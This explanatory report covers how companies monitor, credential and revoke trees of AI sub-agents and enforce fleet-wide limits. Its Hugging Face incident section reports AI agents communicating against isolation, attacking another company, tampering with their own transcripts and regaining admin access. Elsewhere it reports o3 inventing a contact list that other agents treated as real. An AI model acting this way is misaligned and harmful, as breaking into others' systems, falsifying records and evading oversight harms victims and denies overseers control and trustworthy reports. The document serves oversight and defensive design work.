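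Context disappears because a parent agent usually receives only a summary of the work. A report from the fifth level of an OpenClaw tree passes through four other sub-agents before it reaches the main agent. Suppose one of the quoted prices applies only if the factory pays in advance. If each sub-agent on the way up has an 80% chance of keeping that detail, it has a 0.8^4, or about 41%, chance of reaching the main agent. The full transcripts may still contain the detail, but Reid and colleagues point out that the reasoning behind a decision is spread over several of them.

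A parent that receives a result without its history may also trust something nobody checked. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. These agents were peers rather than parents and sub-agents, and newer models may be more careful. But a parent that receives only a file name from a sub-agent also cannot tell whether the file contains anything.

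#### When the parent stops first

A monitor that treats sub-agents as stopped when their parent stops will miss any that are still running. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent, but its sub-agents continue running "invisibly and ungoverned". For example, the factory might stop its purchasing agent after a mistaken order while three sub-agents are still negotiating with suppliers. The dashboard would show the purchasing agent as stopped, but the sub-agents would keep sending emails, and one of them might place another order. No one would receive their reports, because the purchasing agent they reported to would no longer exist.

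Reid and colleagues present this as a possible failure, not an actual incident, and don't estimate how common it is. They think it points to a gap in how an organisation manages the identities and life cycles of its agents. Current products try to close this gap. In both OpenClaw and Cloudflare's toolkit, stopping a parent can also stop the sub-agents below it. If OpenClaw can't cancel all of them during a reset, it reports a failure and keeps the parent's conversation so that someone can investigate.

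Stopping the sub-agents may leave other work running. A sub-agent on Cloudflare's service can start a workflow, a background job that may run for a long time, and parent agents "do not automatically list or control" these jobs. It can also schedule its own work for later, so a monitor that counts only what is running on Monday would miss a sub-agent due to send an email on Thursday.

### What should a sub-agent's record pass back?

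When a sub-agent finishes, its parent receives an answer, but the policy engine also needs some information about how the sub-agent got it. Kaptein and colleagues call this problem delegation provenance and leave it unsolved.

One example is a bank with an information barrier, which keeps its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. Each side has an agent. The advisory agent reads about a pending takeover, then asks the trading agent for help, perhaps with a summary of the bank's recent trades in the target company. The answer may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent now holds together with the confidential data. Each agent had permission for what it did, so only a monitor that can track both agents' actions could detect the breach.

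Kaptein and colleagues propose that at least two facts should pass back from a sub-agent to the policy engine: the highest sensitivity level of any data the sub-agent accessed, and a tag for each information barrier involved. The parent's model doesn't need to receive them. Suppose a parent has read only level 1 data on a scale of 5, while its sub-agent has read level 4 data and returned a short summary. Under the rule that divides the highest level by five, an email from the parent to an outsider would score 0.2 without the sub-agent's level and 0.8 with it.

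Each sub-agent would also have to inherit its parent's tags. A new sub-agent has no history, so the engine might treat it as belonging to neither side of the barrier. The advisory agent could then tell the sub-agent about the takeover and ask it to place a trade. If the sub-agent inherited the advisory agent's tags when it started, the engine could block the trade.

Passing back only the highest level is simple, but it can restrict the parent too much. A sub-agent may open one confidential document and return only a date from it, yet its parent would still get the document's level. This happens more often as the tree grows. If each of 30 sub-agents has an independent 5% chance of opening a level 4 document, the main agent has a 79% chance of ending up at level 4 or above. The engine might then block most of the main agent's emails, including harmless ones. Lowering the level safely would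 require judging whether the sub-agent's answer reveals anything confidential, and an automated judge can get this wrong.

It is also unclear whether a sub-agent's violations should count against its parent. Kaptein and colleagues propose that an organisation set a budget for the expected number of violations across its fleet. Suppose a sub-agent five levels below the main agent takes an action with a 30% chance of breaking a rule. If the 0.3 expected violations are also counted for the main agent and each of the four sub-agents in between, the fleet's total rises by 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, although at most one violation occurred. If they are counted only for the sub-agent that acted, a parent could delegate every risky step and have none of the risk counted against it.

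Kaptein and colleagues say the answer depends on how an organisation wants to assign responsibility within a tree of agents. A reasonable solution would be to count each possible violation once in the fleet's total but show it in the record of every agent above the one involved. The bank could then keep an accurate total and still find the agent that delegated the risky work.

### The Hugging Face incident

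In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, for which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

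OpenAI's own technical report gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test whose agents are using an improvised message board, but let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to take a compromised internal service offline. Cybersecurity tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
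| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which operated the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until four days after that disclosure, nine days after the attack began. It announced the connection as part of a joint response with Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026).

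OpenAI had received earlier signs that its agents were communicating. One of its teams had seen an agent use a message board in late May, and the staff who handled the alert of 27 June also knew about a message board. OpenAI says the messages' significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Either way, some of the necessary information had reached OpenAI, so a more complete log might not have helped unless someone had understood what it meant.

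#### Agents that nobody's agent had started

OpenAI's test runs started the 1,200 agents in parallel, each in its own sandbox and with its own task. The agents did not create one another, so the incident is not an example of an owner losing track of how many agents one agent has created. OpenAI contrasts this setup with its official collaboration tool, which lets a model launch sub-agents and exchange information with them.

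Once the agents were in contact, however, they began to divide work much as a tree of sub-agents would. According to METR, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all those sent while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

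Even a complete and correct list of which agent started which would have shown none of this, only 1,200 unrelated agents, each working on its own test. Such a list doesn't show whose task an agent is really doing. To detect that, a monitor also has to track messages between agents, including those sent through systems not intended for messaging.

Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. These agents shared no parent with the earlier ones, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before.

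#### How much the records can show

METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Even so, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data.

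METR found clear evidence that agents had tampered with their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These transcripts showed a different action or result from the real one. The cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that agents altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, though the two organisations may mean different logs. A monitor should keep its records where the agents cannot change them.

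The test conditions also limit what can be inferred from the incident about ordinary use. OpenAI reports that one of its standard safeguards, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The company ran these preliminary experiments itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. They suggest that a monitor can catch many harmful actions individually, even if it does not recognise that the agents are working together.

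### Does creating sub-agents defeat the monitor?

How hard a sub-agent is to monitor depends mostly on how it starts. If it starts through a governed platform, the software that creates it can also record it. But if the parent agent uses its own script or an account the company doesn't know about, the platform may have to rely on indirect evidence.

| What the monitor needs | Sub-agent started through the platform | Sub-agent started outside it |
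|---|---|---|
| Existence | The platform logs the start | A model provider's bill or unusual network traffic may reveal it |
| Ancestry | The platform records the parent, though not work that other agents pass on later | Investigators have to piece it together from files and messages |
| Authority | The platform can record whose request and which login the sub-agent used | Other systems may record only the parent's login |
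| Context | The platform can keep the transcript, but someone has to read it | The transcript may be on an unknown machine, or may not exist |
| Lifetime | The platform can list the sub-agents still running | It may come to light only when it does something noticeable |

A central monitor can find every sub-agent started through the platform, and most of the remaining work is connecting the records and reading the right ones. Sub-agents started outside the platform come much closer to defeating central monitoring. A setting such as OpenClaw's limit on sub-agent levels doesn't help there, because it controls OpenClaw's own tool for starting sub-agents and not a script that starts an agent in some other way.

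A monitor that misses the start of one sub-agent can also miss many others. In a full tree with OpenClaw's default settings, each first-level sub-agent has 780 more below it. If one of these first-level sub-agents and all its descendants started outside the platform, the monitor would miss 781 of the 3,905 sub-agents, or 20%. If a sub-agent on the lowest level started outside, the monitor would miss only that one. A company that can't prevent every outside start should therefore concentrate on the agents near the top of the tree, for example by not letting them run code.

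People can sometimes control what a sub-agent does without knowing that it exists. If every route to the factory's bank account passes through an approval gate, a €42,000 payment by an unregistered sub-agent will still have to wait for approval. But the gate does not stop the sub-agent from writing to suppliers from its own email account.

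## Can permissions and shutdown orders reach every agent that was created?

If a company's bank, suppliers and databases all require proof of permission, an unregistered sub-agent can do only what its proof allows. Revoking permission is harder, because an order to stop can miss a sub-agent or arrive after a service has already accepted the sub-agent's request. The systems researchers have designed to solve this are still prototypes.

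### A permission that narrows at each step

Suppose the head of procurement gives the purchasing agent a credential, a short signed file that lists what its holder may do, for the day's work. The purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to collect quotations, and that sub-agent starts another to read one supplier's price list. Under a rule engineers call attenuation, each agent gives the one it starts a new credential that permits less than its own.

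| Holder | Who signed the credential | Permitted actions | Expires | Further levels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Head of procurement | Request quotations from approved suppliers and place orders of up to €5,000 | 18:00 | 2 |
| First sub-agent | Purchasing agent | Request quotations for air filters from three suppliers | 12:00 | 1 |
| Second sub-agent | First sub-agent | Read one supplier's price list | 10:30 | 0 |

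Every agent signs with its own private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Each credential contains the public key of the agent that receives it, which links the three credentials into a chain.

When the second sub-agent asks for the price list, it sends all three credentials. The supplier checks the first signature with the head of procurement's public key, which the factory provided when it opened an account. The first credential contains the purchasing agent's public key, which the supplier uses to check the second signature, and the second credential contains the key for checking the third. The supplier then confirms that no credential permits more, lasts longer or allows more levels of delegation than the one before it, and that the last one covers the request. Finally, it asks the sub-agent to sign a random number with its private key, which a thief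 who had copied only the credentials could not do.

The supplier never has to contact the factory. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) presents a prototype that checks such chains offline. A check took less than a millisecond, and the time increased in proportion to the chain's length.

The second sub-agent could write and sign a credential for placing an order, but the supplier would reject it because the first sub-agent had no permission to order. The same limits apply to a sub-agent that starts outside the governance platform, which gets nothing from the supplier unless it has a credential. If it does, its request includes the key of every agent above it, so the factory can trace the request even if the registry doesn't list the sub-agent.

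#### Copying the parent's key

This only works if each agent has its own key. If the purchasing agent gave its private key to a sub-agent, the supplier could not tell the two apart. The sub-agent could place €5,000 orders until 18:00 and share the key with any number of other agents, regardless of the limit on levels. The factory could not stop the sub-agent without also stopping the purchasing agent.

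According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations already run agents on shared API keys (passwords for software), and only 21.9% give agents their own identities.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes one defence that ties each agent's key to a piece of hardware and adds a counter to every signature. If two copies of a key are in use, the service will eventually receive the same counter value twice and revoke the credential. Copies that contact different services might go undetected unless the services compare their counts. The hardware also cannot stop a parent agent from signing requests that its sub-agent has written.

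### From capability systems to AI agents

Capability systems, which researchers have studied since the 1960s, use the same idea. In these systems, a program can open a file only if it holds an unforgeable token for that file. It can give another program a weaker token, such as one that permits reading but not writing.

In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues applied a similar idea to web services with macaroons. Any holder of a macaroon can add a restriction, such as an earlier expiry, but nobody can remove one. The holder puts the restriction and the macaroon's current seal through a one-way function to produce a new seal, and passes on only the new one. Removing the restriction would require the old seal, which nobody can work out from the new one. But anyone who obtains a copy of an ordinary macaroon can use it, because the service doesn't require a particular holder's signature.

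South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation for AI agents in 2025. Their proposal would extend OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), it keeps the agent's identity separate from the user's. A service can then tell that an agent made the request, and on whose behalf.

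### How much of this companies can use today

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources for their April 2026 survey. They concluded that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace a request back to a person. OAuth handles one step well, because a token can name both the user and the agent acting for them. But no widely used format covers the agents further down the chain.

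Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. A supplier's software can't determine whether "catalogue access" is narrower than "quotation requests" unless somebody has defined how the two relate.

Only one of the ten standards, drafts and guidelines that the survey rated was production-ready. It combines SPIFFE and WIMSE to give each running program a short-lived certificate of its identity. The payments company Block uses both in production, alongside OAuth. Its experience is good evidence that companies can identify their agents reliably, but the certificates do not specify what an agent may do.

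Later sources support this. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that A2A, a protocol agents use to give one another tasks, does not yet standardise chains of delegation. In November, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) described A2A and MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, as covering the identity of the two parties and broad categories of permission. The finer limits on delegated authority in the survey come from research proposals. The survey covered research, not companies' internal systems, so some company may be checking longer chains without having published anything about it.

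There are many proposals for a standard. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (October 2026) cites five Internet-Drafts on certificates, delegation or revocation. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, and most drafts never become standards. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a draft from July 2026, combines existing OAuth extensions so that people can give agents narrowed credentials and later withdraw them along with everything derived from them. The security section of another draft, AIMS, still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it. The gap they found in April therefore seems to remain, although several groups are trying to fill it.

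### Taking a permission back

A supplier that checks credentials without contacting the factory also doesn't learn when the factory withdraws an agent's permission. If the head of procurement withdraws the purchasing agent's permission at 10:00, the credential still looks valid until it expires at 18:00. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) uses the term "zombie agents" for sub-agents that keep working with valid credentials after their parent has stopped.

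The simplest remedy is to make permissions expire sooner. OAuth access tokens often last 15 to 60 minutes, and software can do a lot in that time. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that at 100 calls a second, a one-minute delay allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls. In one of Deochake's tests, five agents together made only about four calls a second, but at that rate they would still make about 14,000 in an hour.

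A service can also check with the issuer before each action that the credential is still valid. The factory could then withdraw a permission almost immediately, but a service that has lost its connection to the issuer must either refuse all requests or risk accepting a withdrawn credential. Deochake points out that South and colleagues' proposal relies on this connection.

#### Heartbeats

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, proposes instead that a parent agent regularly send its sub-agents permission to continue. The sub-agents lose access when these messages cease, so the parent does not have to send an order to stop.

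At fixed intervals, the parent signs a short message called a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current interval. Each sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the request. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent and signed by the parent, that the sub-agent's credential belongs to this parent, and that the sub-agent signed the request. For these checks, the service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. After someone stops the parent, the last heartbeat soon becomes too old to pass the check.

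The longest time for which a sub-agent can continue is

W + Δ + ε,

where W is the greatest age of a heartbeat that the service accepts, Δ is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the greatest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds and mostly uses a W of 30 seconds, which gives 40 seconds. With an interval of 30 seconds and the same tolerance of three intervals, W is 90 seconds. The longest delay is then 120 seconds, plus any difference between the clocks.

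In a deeper tree, the delay also depends on which agents' heartbeats the service checks. Suppose the factory stops its purchasing agent, which has four levels of sub-agents below it.

| What the service checks | Longest delay on the first level | Longest delay on the fourth level |
|---|---|---|
| The heartbeats of every agent above | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Only the direct parent's heartbeat, and each parent stops sending when it loses its own | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
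| Only the direct parent's heartbeat, and a parent in between keeps sending | 2 minutes | Until the credential expires |

In the second case, the delays add up to 4 × 120 = 480 seconds, because each level keeps the next one going until it loses access itself. In the third case, a single sub-agent that ignores the rule can keep everything below it running. That could last 24 hours, the credential lifetime Deochake suggests.

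Deochake's step-by-step procedure checks only one parent. But he writes that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the tree, which suggests that the service should check the whole chain. Each additional heartbeat takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to verify, so a company has little reason to check only one parent.

Deochake supports the limit with pen-and-paper proofs. He also tested the scheme on a workstation, in simulated networks and with small groups of agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but not in a real deployment. When he stopped the parent of five agents, the five made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. When the agents used one-hour OAuth tokens instead, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour.

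One test used a main agent and 48 sub-agents, arranged in a tree with four levels, including the main agent's. All 48 sub-agents lost access within 16 seconds after the main agent was stopped, under the limit of 20 seconds, and the deepest took no longer than the others. In another test, a sub-agent two levels down lost access after 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass, although it is slightly more than the theoretical 8 seconds.

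He describes the scheme as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that figure comes from comparing 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token. The improvement over five-minute certificates is 7.5-fold.

Lost heartbeats can also stop agents that should keep working. In a simulation in which the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when they tolerated heartbeats up to three intervals old, and 1.11% when they tolerated only one interval. The stricter setting would halve the factory's longest delay to one minute, but it would also interrupt legitimate work more often.

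The scheme fails if someone steals the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can then sign new heartbeats. Services would have to learn of the theft over a network, and the scheme was meant to remove that dependence. Deochake therefore wants the key kept in secure hardware.

Heartbeats also do nothing until someone notices a problem and stops the parent. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until nine days after it started. With a delay that long, it hardly matters whether the shutdown itself takes two minutes or an hour.

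### When a sub-agent has two parents

A sub-agent can have more than one parent. Suppose the factory's purchasing agent and maintenance agent both use the same sub-agent to translate technical documents. If the factory withdraws only the purchasing agent's permission to use it, the translator should keep working for the maintenance agent. A system that stops everything below the withdrawn link would stop the translator for both agents.

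Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat permissions as a network of links that begin at a trusted source, such as the head of procurement. An agent keeps its permission as long as at least one unbroken path connects it to such a source. If G is the network and e is the withdrawn link, the agents that should lose their permission are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

Here reach(G) means the agents with a path from a trusted source, and the backslash means "without". The formula gives the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards.

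It also covers sub-agents at other companies. If the translator had a sub-agent on another firm's servers and both depended entirely on the withdrawn link, both should stop. A factory that cancelled only the agents in its own registry would miss the sub-agent.

Software has to check simultaneous withdrawals together. If the factory withdraws both parents' links at once and the software checks each separately, each check will show that the other link still supports the translator, so the translator keeps its access although no valid path remains. On randomly generated networks, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

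Liu and colleagues proved that their rule selects the right agents and tested it on 500 recorded runs of workflows in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 320 cases, a shared agent had another valid parent. VERA kept the agent's permission in all of these cases, while the method that stops everything below the link always removed it. A method limited to one organisation's own agents selected the right agents in only 49% of 1,960 withdrawals.

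The runs used real software but controlled tasks rather than a company's daily work. They repeated each of 25 set-ups 20 times, so the 320 cases probably represent only 16 different ones. VERA's perfect score largely follows from how the paper defines the right answer. A more informative result is that 13 of the 25 set-ups contained an agent with more than one parent, which suggests that the problem is not just theoretical. An examination of published LangGraph applications also found many such agents.

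VERA assumes that permission from either parent is enough. If a payment needed approval from both parents, losing either approval should stop the payment, so the company would need a different rule. VERA also determines only who should lose permission, and other systems have to deliver that decision. A service will continue to accept the old credential until it receives the decision.

### Actions already under way

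Even when every service has been notified that a permission has ended, earlier requests may still take effect. For example, the purchasing agent might reserve 200 filters and place a message in the supplier's queue to confirm the order at noon. At 11:00, the factory cancels the task, revokes the credential and checks that the agent's program has ended. The supplier's software still confirms the order at noon, because it accepted the message while the permission was valid and does not check again.

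Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to argue that all three of the factory's checks could succeed without ending the purchase. In MCP and A2A, for instance, a cancellation is a request to stop and does not prove that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that establishes when a withdrawn permission can no longer cause any new action, a state they call root-scoped quiescence.

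A central ledger first retires the permission, so that no agent can pass it on or derive a new one from it. Each service then sets up a fence, a point in its records after which it refuses any action that depends on the retired permission. A service may still accept such actions between these two steps, so it has to account for each one.

The services must also account for every message they sent one another, because the supplier's ordering system and its warehouse could both report no waiting work while a message is on its way between them. A shared sub-agent, such as the translator, may continue only after a new check confirms that a different permission covers its remaining work.

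The procedure can confirm that the retired permission has no remaining effect, identify something that is still active, or end without enough evidence to tell. If a service provides no usable evidence, the result stays uncertain however long the factory waits. Leaving it uncertain is inconvenient, but safer than assuming that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang prove the procedure's safety under certain assumptions, including that the factory has listed every service the permission could affect. Their software test involved no real outside services, and all 17 scenarios ended as expected. The late action went through in the two runs that used only cancellation and in one that retired the permission without a fence. It failed in the two runs that retired the permission and used a fence. A separate checking program rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately altered. These results support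 the logic of the design, but they do not show that banks and suppliers would be able or willing to provide the necessary records.

The procedure also does not undo earlier actions. If the supplier confirmed the order before setting up the fence, the factory has still bought the filters.

### Restricting agents without stopping them

Sometimes a company wants to limit an agent during an investigation. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the authority an agent has received, D, from the part it may use at time t, E(t). E(t) can shrink and recover but never exceeds D (E(t) ⊆ D).

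If a monitor reports that the purchasing agent has read a malicious invoice, for example, the platform could let that agent's sub-agents look up prices but not place orders. Their credentials would remain valid. If a sub-agent reads a malicious web page, the platform also re-examines what the purchasing agent above it may do with the result. Unrelated tasks continue. By default, the platform refuses a request when it lacks the necessary information about the chain.

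Khan and Syed illustrate their model with worked examples but report no measurements. Their approach needs current information about every relevant agent in the chain, so a service that checks credentials offline could not apply it fully. It also relies on a monitor to detect that something is wrong.

### What a valid permission still allows

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. The first sub-agent is allowed to ask suppliers for quotations, and it could reveal the factory's confidential maximum price in one of those requests. Its credential would still pass every check. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, current methods verify the certificate or token, not the instructions the model is following, so an agent can pass the check and then obey a malicious instruction a moment later. Narrow permissions limit the damage, because a sub-agent that might leak a price still can't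 order anything. But permissions are narrowed separately for each credential, which doesn't limit what several sub-agents spend together.

Credentials also can't control access to services that don't require them. A supplier that takes orders by email may accept one from a sub-agent with its own email account, even after the factory has withdrawn all the sub-agent's permissions. Otsuka and colleagues also warn that once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can use every tool there, because the server doesn't check its permission for each one. The factory can require credentials for its own databases, mail server and payment system, but it can't make its suppliers do the same.

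A sub-agent that loses a permission can keep running, using computing time and trying services that don't check permissions. The one service almost every sub-agent needs is its model. If the model's provider also required a recent heartbeat, the sub-agents of a stopped parent would soon be unable to work out their next step. This would not stop a sub-agent that runs a model on its own machine.

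## Can a limit on all the agents together be kept when they run in many places?

A company can stay within a total spending limit even when its offices lose contact with one another, if it gives each office a share of the money in advance. The same method works for most rules about sums and counts. It does not work for a rule that depends on what each agent has learned, because there is no quantity to divide. Under such a rule, an agent that loses contact with the others has to stop or risk breaking the rule.

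### One cap and three records

A gate next to an agent can check most rules by itself, but some rules depend on what other agents have done. To enforce a cap on total daily spending, the gate needs to know how much every agent has spent that day. For a limit of one message per customer per day, it needs to know whether another agent has already written to that customer, and for a barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders, it needs to know which agents have received which information. Kaptein and colleagues' policy function reads these facts from the shared state, a small ledger of tags and counters that the policy engine updates as agents complete steps.

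Suppose a company caps its agents' spending at $1,000,000 a day. The agents run in America, Europe and Asia, and each region has its own gate with its own copy of the ledger. The agents have spent $950,000 so far today, and all three copies show this correctly. Within the same few seconds, an agent in each region asks to pay $50,000. Each gate's copy shows $50,000 left, so each gate approves the payment. When the copies synchronise, the total is $1,100,000, which is $100,000 over the cap.

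Each gate applied the rule correctly to a figure that was already out of date. If n regions each record that an amount R is left, they can together spend nR before they synchronise, which exceeds the cap by (n − 1)R. With 20 regions instead of three, the company could overspend by $950,000. The risk is also greater early in the day, because if the three regions lost contact before anyone had spent anything, they could spend $3,000,000.

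The obvious remedy is a single central ledger that every gate checks before each payment. The ledger has to check the total and add the new payment in one step. If it added a payment only after the bank had confirmed it, two payments that together exceed the limit could both pass the check before either was added, even on a single computer. Checking the ledger adds a delay, but this hardly matters for office work. It is harder to decide what to do when a region can't reach the ledger at all.

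### What Gilbert and Lynch proved

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved this in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency means the service responds as if a single machine handled all requests one at a time, so anyone who asks after a change gets the new value. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. A partition is a break in the network that splits the machines into separate groups, and a service tolerates partitions if it keeps its other guarantees during one.

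The proof supposes that the connection between Europe and Asia fails. An agent in Europe then pays $50,000, and the European gate records the payment. When an agent in Asia asks how much is left, the Asian gate has to answer if it is to be available. It has received the same messages as if Europe had paid nothing, so it gives the same answer, $50,000, which is now wrong. Better software can't solve this, because the record of the payment has not reached Asia.

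Gilbert and Lynch show that the result still holds if every machine has a clock and every message either arrives within a known time or is lost. But a clock lets a gate distinguish a lost message from a slow one by waiting a fixed time for a reply, so the gate needs to use old figures only when messages have been lost. They also describe a weaker guarantee, under which the records agree again within a fixed time after the connection returns. The company would then soon discover that it had overspent, but too late to prevent it.

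When a region is cut off, the company therefore has the same choice as when a policy engine fails. It can block the region's payments, which protects the cap, or let them continue using the last known figure and accept that spending may exceed the cap. It can choose separately for each rule. For example, it might let agents keep sending marketing emails, because a second email to the same customer is only a nuisance, but block payments, because an extra $50,000 payment may be impossible to recover.

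Kaptein and colleagues think records that catch up later are good enough for most rules, but that the most sensitive information barriers may need an up-to-date view, which requires more coordination. Their reference implementation, Kyvvu's engine, uses records that catch up later, and they acknowledge that it "may miss violations in high-concurrency edge cases", meaning when many agents act at nearly the same time. This can happen while the network is working normally, as in the example of the three payments.

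They don't estimate how often the engine misses a violation. In a fleet as busy as Anthropic's, a one-second delay would mean the engine checked about 370 decisions without the latest facts. Few of these would involve a shared limit, but the problem grows with the fleet, and companies with large fleets need such an engine most.

### Dividing the allowance in advance

A spending cap requires weaker consistency than the kind in Gilbert and Lynch's proof. No region needs the current total, as long as the regions' combined spending cannot exceed the cap.

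Database designers used this idea long before AI agents. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) covers totals that many people change at once, such as the number of items in stock. Databases usually locked such a record until one person's transaction had finished, so everyone else had to wait while a customer decided. O'Neil's method reserves only the amount a transaction may need and leaves the rest available. Before reserving this amount, the database checks that it will be available whether the other open transactions are completed or cancelled. If a supplier has 100 filters and open orders have reserved 70, the database rejects a new order for 40, even though cancellations may free some of the 70.

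O'Neil gives the example of a corporation closing a deal across several continents over unreliable connections. An escrow officer first withdraws the necessary money from the company's general account. If a hurricane or a revolution then cuts off one of the sites, only this money is tied up, and the company can carry on with its other business.

O'Neil's method reserves money for one transaction at a time, but a company could extend it by giving each region a standing share of the cap. With $50,000 left, it might assign $20,000 to America, $20,000 to Europe and $10,000 to Asia. All three gates would block the $50,000 payments, and the total would stay at $950,000. Each gate needs only its own share and record of payments, so the cap holds even if every connection between the regions fails.

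When the cap is divided into regional shares, some of the allowance may go unused. The cap had room for one of the three payments, but now none of them can go ahead until the regions combine their shares. Or suppose Europe needs $30,000 for several small purchases, America needs $5,000 and Asia needs nothing. Europe has to stop at $20,000, while $25,000 goes unused in the other two regions.

Once the regions are in contact, they can rebalance their shares. If America gives Europe $10,000, the American gate has to reduce its own share before it sends the message that increases Europe's. If the message gets lost, the $10,000 stays idle until someone corrects the error, but the cap still holds. If Europe's share increased first, both regions might spend the same $10,000. Each transfer also needs a unique number, so that a message that arrives twice doesn't increase Europe's share twice.

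A central reserve would leave less money in regions that don't need it. The company could start the day by giving each region $200,000 and keeping $400,000 back. A region running low would request another $50,000 from headquarters, so a single request would cover 100 payments of $500. Larger shares let a region work longer without a connection, but leave more money idle if the region doesn't use it.

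Someone also has to decide who gets the last of the money. Kaptein and colleagues leave open the similar question of which tasks to stop when their fleet-wide risk budget runs out.

### Which limits can be divided?

| Rule | What the company can divide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may spend at most $1,000,000 a day | The money | One region may run out while another has money left |
| At most 100 sub-agents may run at once | The 100 places | Free places in one region don't help another |
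| At least 200 filters must stay in stock | The filters above 200 | A region may refuse an order that the total stock could cover |
| Each customer may receive one message a day | The customers | A customer whose region is cut off may receive no message |
| No agent may combine the advisers' and the traders' information | Nothing, unless every agent belongs to one side from the start | No agent can work for both sides, even on unrelated matters |

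A limit of one message can't be divided among three regions, but the company can assign each customer to one region and let only that region's gate approve messages to them. That gate keeps the only count for the customer, so it never needs data from the other gates.

The information barrier is harder to keep because it can't be divided into shares for each location. Suppose an adviser's agent in London reads about a pending takeover and emails a summary to an agent in New York. If the email arrives before the update to the shared ledger, the New York gate has no record that its agent has received confidential information, so it may allow the agent to trade in the target company's shares.

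The bank could attach a confidentiality tag to the email, so that the warning arrives with the information. But this works only if the email passes through software that adds the tag, and an agent may have other ways to send the summary. Assigning each agent permanently to the advisers or the traders is simpler, because a local gate can then deny it access to the other side's data and tools without checking the ledger. The gate still has to block messages between the two sides.

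### A budget for a whole agent tree

Giving sub-agents narrower credentials than their parent agent has doesn't by itself keep the whole group within its budget. A purchasing agent with a limit of €5,000 could give ten sub-agents a limit of €4,000 each, and together they could spend €40,000.

The factory can prevent this by making the parent divide its remaining budget. If the purchasing agent has already spent €800, it can give three sub-agents €1,400 each and keep nothing for itself. They can divide their shares again, but the whole tree can never spend more than the original €5,000. If the tree grew to the 3,905 sub-agents that OpenClaw's default settings allow, the monitor would have more agents to track, but they would still have only €4,200 between them, or about €1.08 each.

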